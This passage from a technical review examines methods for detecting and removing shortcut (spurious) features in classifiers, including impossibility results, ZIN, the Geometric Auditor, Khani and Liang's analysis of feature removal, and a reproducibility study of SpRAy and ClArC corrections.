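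| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape defines the label: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape defines the label: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour defines the label: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour defines the label: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are the same in both worlds. Both features match the label in 63.75% of images, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. An image whose label matches only its shape is a counterexample in the first world and a mislabelled image in the second.

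Knowing which environment each image came from would let us identify the core feature as the one that agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment. This assumes that the core feature's relationship to the label is stable across environments and the shortcut's is not.

### An impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label, and assume that the data mix several environments and that the learner sees only inputs and labels. They show that, for any such distribution, a different process with different core features could have generated exactly the same data, and that at least one of those features was a shortcut in the original process. The theorem concerns the whole distribution, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help. A method can still succeed if it has the right assumption built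 in.

The same limit applies to weights, because training can only process the information it receives. If $W$ stands for which world we are in and $I$ for mutual information, then

$$I(W; \theta_T) \le I(W; D) = 0,$$

provided that the starting weights and the seed do not depend on $W$. BEE does not meet this condition, because its starting weights come from the class names, which might be "waterbird" in one world and "lake" in the other.

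Lin and colleagues also trained models on both versions of the coloured digits and tested them on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy when shape defines the label | Accuracy when colour defines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

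EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a first ERM model to divide the data into artificial environments, then tries to learn features that predict the label equally well in all of them. It assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut. In both versions, that model relies on colour because it is the better predictor, so EIIL discards colour even when it is the valid feature. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) applies the same kind of criterion to the true environments, and was the only method of the four to do well on both versions.

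### What the outside information must do

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, replaces environment labels with an extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. They prove that it identifies the core features under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- Once the core features are known, no grouping $\rho(Z)$ of the examples gives further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_{\text{core}}, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{core}})$.
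- For every shortcut, some grouping changes how the shortcut relates to the label: $H(Y \mid X_{\text{shortcut}}) - H(Y \mid X_{\text{shortcut}}, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$.

A grouping that uses the labels can violate the first condition. If someone divides the digits by whether shape matches the label, shape always agrees with the label in one part and never in the other, so it looks unstable even if it is the valid feature. Early-learning detectors have this weakness because they divide examples by whether a model predicted the label correctly. They rely on the early model following the shortcut, and they usually also need group labels to choose when to stop.

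Extra variables helped on CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut. In the worst test setting, ERM and ZIN with one other facial attribute as $Z$ both scored 47.6%. ZIN scored 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM scored 75.0% when given gender. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which smiling could produce, so the first condition may not have held exactly.

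The method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) uses a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups from the training data. It trains a classifier whose output correlates strongly with the label in the training data but relates differently to the label in the comparison data. Han and Zou write that obtaining comparison data requires no assumptions, and suggest that a non-uniform resample of the training set could work. The claim that no assumptions are needed seems too strong, because someone could resample the pooled digits so that only colour's agreement rate changes, or only shape's, and the method would then flag whichever feature they had chosen.

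Measuring the correlation more carefully does not distinguish shortcuts from valid features either. *FiLoRA* (2026) examined the mutual information between features and labels in two datasets. In the film genre dataset, some features of visual appearance and setting were more informative about the label than several mostly core features. In the other dataset, the two kinds were about equally informative.

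The diagnostics in earlier sections therefore all depend on some outside information or assumption.

| Diagnostic | What it adds | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| BEE | Class names and a list of class-neutral concepts | The list includes a valid feature |
| GRASP | A pretrained model's expectations, and a task spread over many directions | The intended behaviour is simple and unexpected |
| Early-learning detectors | The assumption that networks learn the shortcut first | The valid feature is easier to learn |
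| Weight norm | The assumption that one kind of solution has larger weights | The order reverses |
| Alignment with metadata classifiers | Labels for a suspected shortcut | Nobody recorded the real shortcut |

### The Geometric Auditor

Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, relies on the assumption that shortcuts are simpler than valid features. The "Geometric Auditor" fits a logistic regression to the inputs and flags any feature whose weight is more than twice the average size:

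$$|w_i| > \tau = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The developer then removes the flagged features and trains a larger network on the rest. Rodriguez-Alvarez presents this as a way to isolate shortcuts without human knowledge.

The main test used the Adult Census dataset, where the task is to predict a person's income. The auditor flagged capital gains, which had a weight of 23.63 against a threshold of 8.71. Capital gains are profits from selling assets, and are ordinarily a form of income. They are therefore relevant to someone who wants to know who has a high income, but a distraction to someone who wants to know how education and working hours affect earnings. The logistic regression has the same weights for either purpose, so the weights alone can't show whether capital gains are a shortcut.

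The stress test has the same ambiguity. Adding very large capital gains to low-income profiles changed all of the original network's predictions and none of the pruned network's. The pruned network's predictions could not change because it no longer received that input. The original network's answer may have been right, since a person with very large capital gains probably has a high income. In a more informative test, Rodriguez-Alvarez changed the marital status in each profile to "husband". This altered 21.18% of predictions before pruning and 7.66% afterwards, though the test does not separate the effects of gender and marriage.

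The threshold is a poor guide to whether a feature is valid. If the weights of a large model were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the rule would flag about 11% of them. The size of a weight also depends on units. If the weights are not penalised, recording capital gains in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would make the weight a thousand times larger and leave every prediction unchanged. The auditor would also wrongly flag body temperature in a model that detects fever, and would miss a shortcut that can't be detected from any single input, such as the XOR of two inputs.

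### When removing a shortcut reduces accuracy

Removing a suspicious feature and checking whether accuracy falls does not reliably show whether the feature is a shortcut or valid. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) explains why. In its simplest example, the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which adds no information beyond them. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

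Consider the solution with the smallest weights that fits this example. Without the shortcut, the model puts weight 2 on $z_1$, for a squared norm of 4. With the shortcut, it puts weight 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, for a squared norm of 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ gives the predictions:

| | Prediction | Error when $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shortcut | $2z_1$ | $2$ |
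| With the shortcut | $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$ | $\lvert 2-\alpha \rvert$ |

Removing the shortcut increases the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, because in that range the shortcut happens to carry useful information about $z_2$, which never varied in training.

Khani and Liang derive the exact condition for linear models of this kind. Let $\theta^*$ and $\beta^*$ be the true weights that produce the label and the shortcut from the core features, and let $\hat{w}$ be the weight that training gives the shortcut. Let $M$ describe how the test data vary in directions that the training data do not cover. Removing the shortcut increases the error exactly when

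$$\hat{w}^2\, \beta^{*\top} M \beta^* < 2\hat{w}\, \beta^{*\top} M \theta^*.$$

Whether a feature is a shortcut or valid depends on the test data, so the weights alone are not enough to tell. Balancing the dataset so that the shortcut and the label are independent does not guarantee that the model will ignore the shortcut.

They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. One network received the photograph and a separate input for whether the person wore earrings, and the other received only the photograph.

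| Group | Share of data | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point while accuracy in the worst group rose by almost 26 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have kept the shortcut. But the earrings are still visible in the photographs, so the second network could have continued to use them.

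Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as with the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. Choosing the worst possible value of the earrings input for each person reduced the lipstick network's accuracy by 15.4 points when the network also received hair colour as an input, and by 16.8 points when it did not. The difference is small but in the direction the linear theory predicts. In the census experiment, however, removing capital gains reduced the effect of the "husband" input.

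### A fair test

Every diagnostic relies on assumptions, so a test of one should include cases where those assumptions are false. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) show how to do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted known artefacts in datasets, verified that the trained networks relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation method. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight important parts of the input also gave false alarms on networks that did not use the artefact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare all types when the shortcut is unknown.

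For weight-based diagnostics, a fair test would need at least three matched training sets. With the coloured borders used on CIFAR-10, they could look like this:

| What defines the label | The other feature | Correct verdict on the border |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Border matches in 95% of images | Shortcut, if the network uses it |
| Object | Border is random | Not a shortcut |
| Border | Object matches in 95% of images | Valid feature |

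The random borders keep the images similar while removing the correlation. The third set would show whether a diagnostic only flags the easiest feature. Each set of matched runs should use the same architecture, starting weights, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of steps, because most of these change the drift on their own. Experimenters should repeat the comparison with several seeds and with both simple and complex shortcuts, and fix the diagnostic's threshold before the final test.

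After training, experimenters should establish the ground truth by changing the border while keeping the object, and recording how many predictions change. This test is needed because a network may not use a planted shortcut. Murali and colleagues found that one network ignored photographs of vehicles that always matched the label. A diagnostic should therefore count as correct when it agrees with the measured reliance. Experimenters should also compare it with a simple analysis of the training data to see whether the weights provide any additional information.

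Estimating a diagnostic's false-positive rate takes many training runs. If it raises no false alarms on 20 networks without a shortcut, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 such networks with no false alarms. Even a 10% false-positive rate can make half of a diagnostic's alarms false. This happens if one network in ten relies on a shortcut and the diagnostic detects 90% of those.

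### The reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender's comparison meets some of these requirements. They used simple and complex shortcuts in five image datasets, four of them in two versions, and applied every correction method to the same trained networks. In eight of the nine resulting datasets, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They trained one network per dataset, and every dataset contained a shortcut, so the study gives no false-positive rate.

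To detect shortcuts, the experimenters used SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which makes a heatmap of the features behind each prediction and groups similar heatmaps together. It was almost perfect when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. When the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, with opacity and label correlated in both classes, SpRAy placed 30 images in one minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. It found no usable groups when the shortcut was gender. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets, mostly after the experimenters inspected the clusters by hand.

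SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some tissue scans. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the networks relied on them. A benchmark that counts only planted shortcuts would score this grouping as an error, even if the network did rely on the bar.

Two of the five correction methods compared, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) alters an image until the network's prediction changes, then asks an "oracle" whether the true class has changed. If not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The table averages the published results for the nine datasets.

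| Correction | Outside information | Average accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.7% |
| Last layer refitted (DFR) | Group labels | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Oracle | 84.1% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it also received the most help. The oracle, a stand-in for a human expert, was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, so it supplied the class definition that the biased network lacked. Bender also helped devise CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified correctly, instead of the held-out images that its designers recommend.

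The tiny validation groups made it hard to choose settings. Even on the medical dataset of ovarian follicles, which had somewhat larger groups, the selected version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, while a version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. On one version of the background-brightness task, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's almost identical ones. A difference of several points between methods on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.
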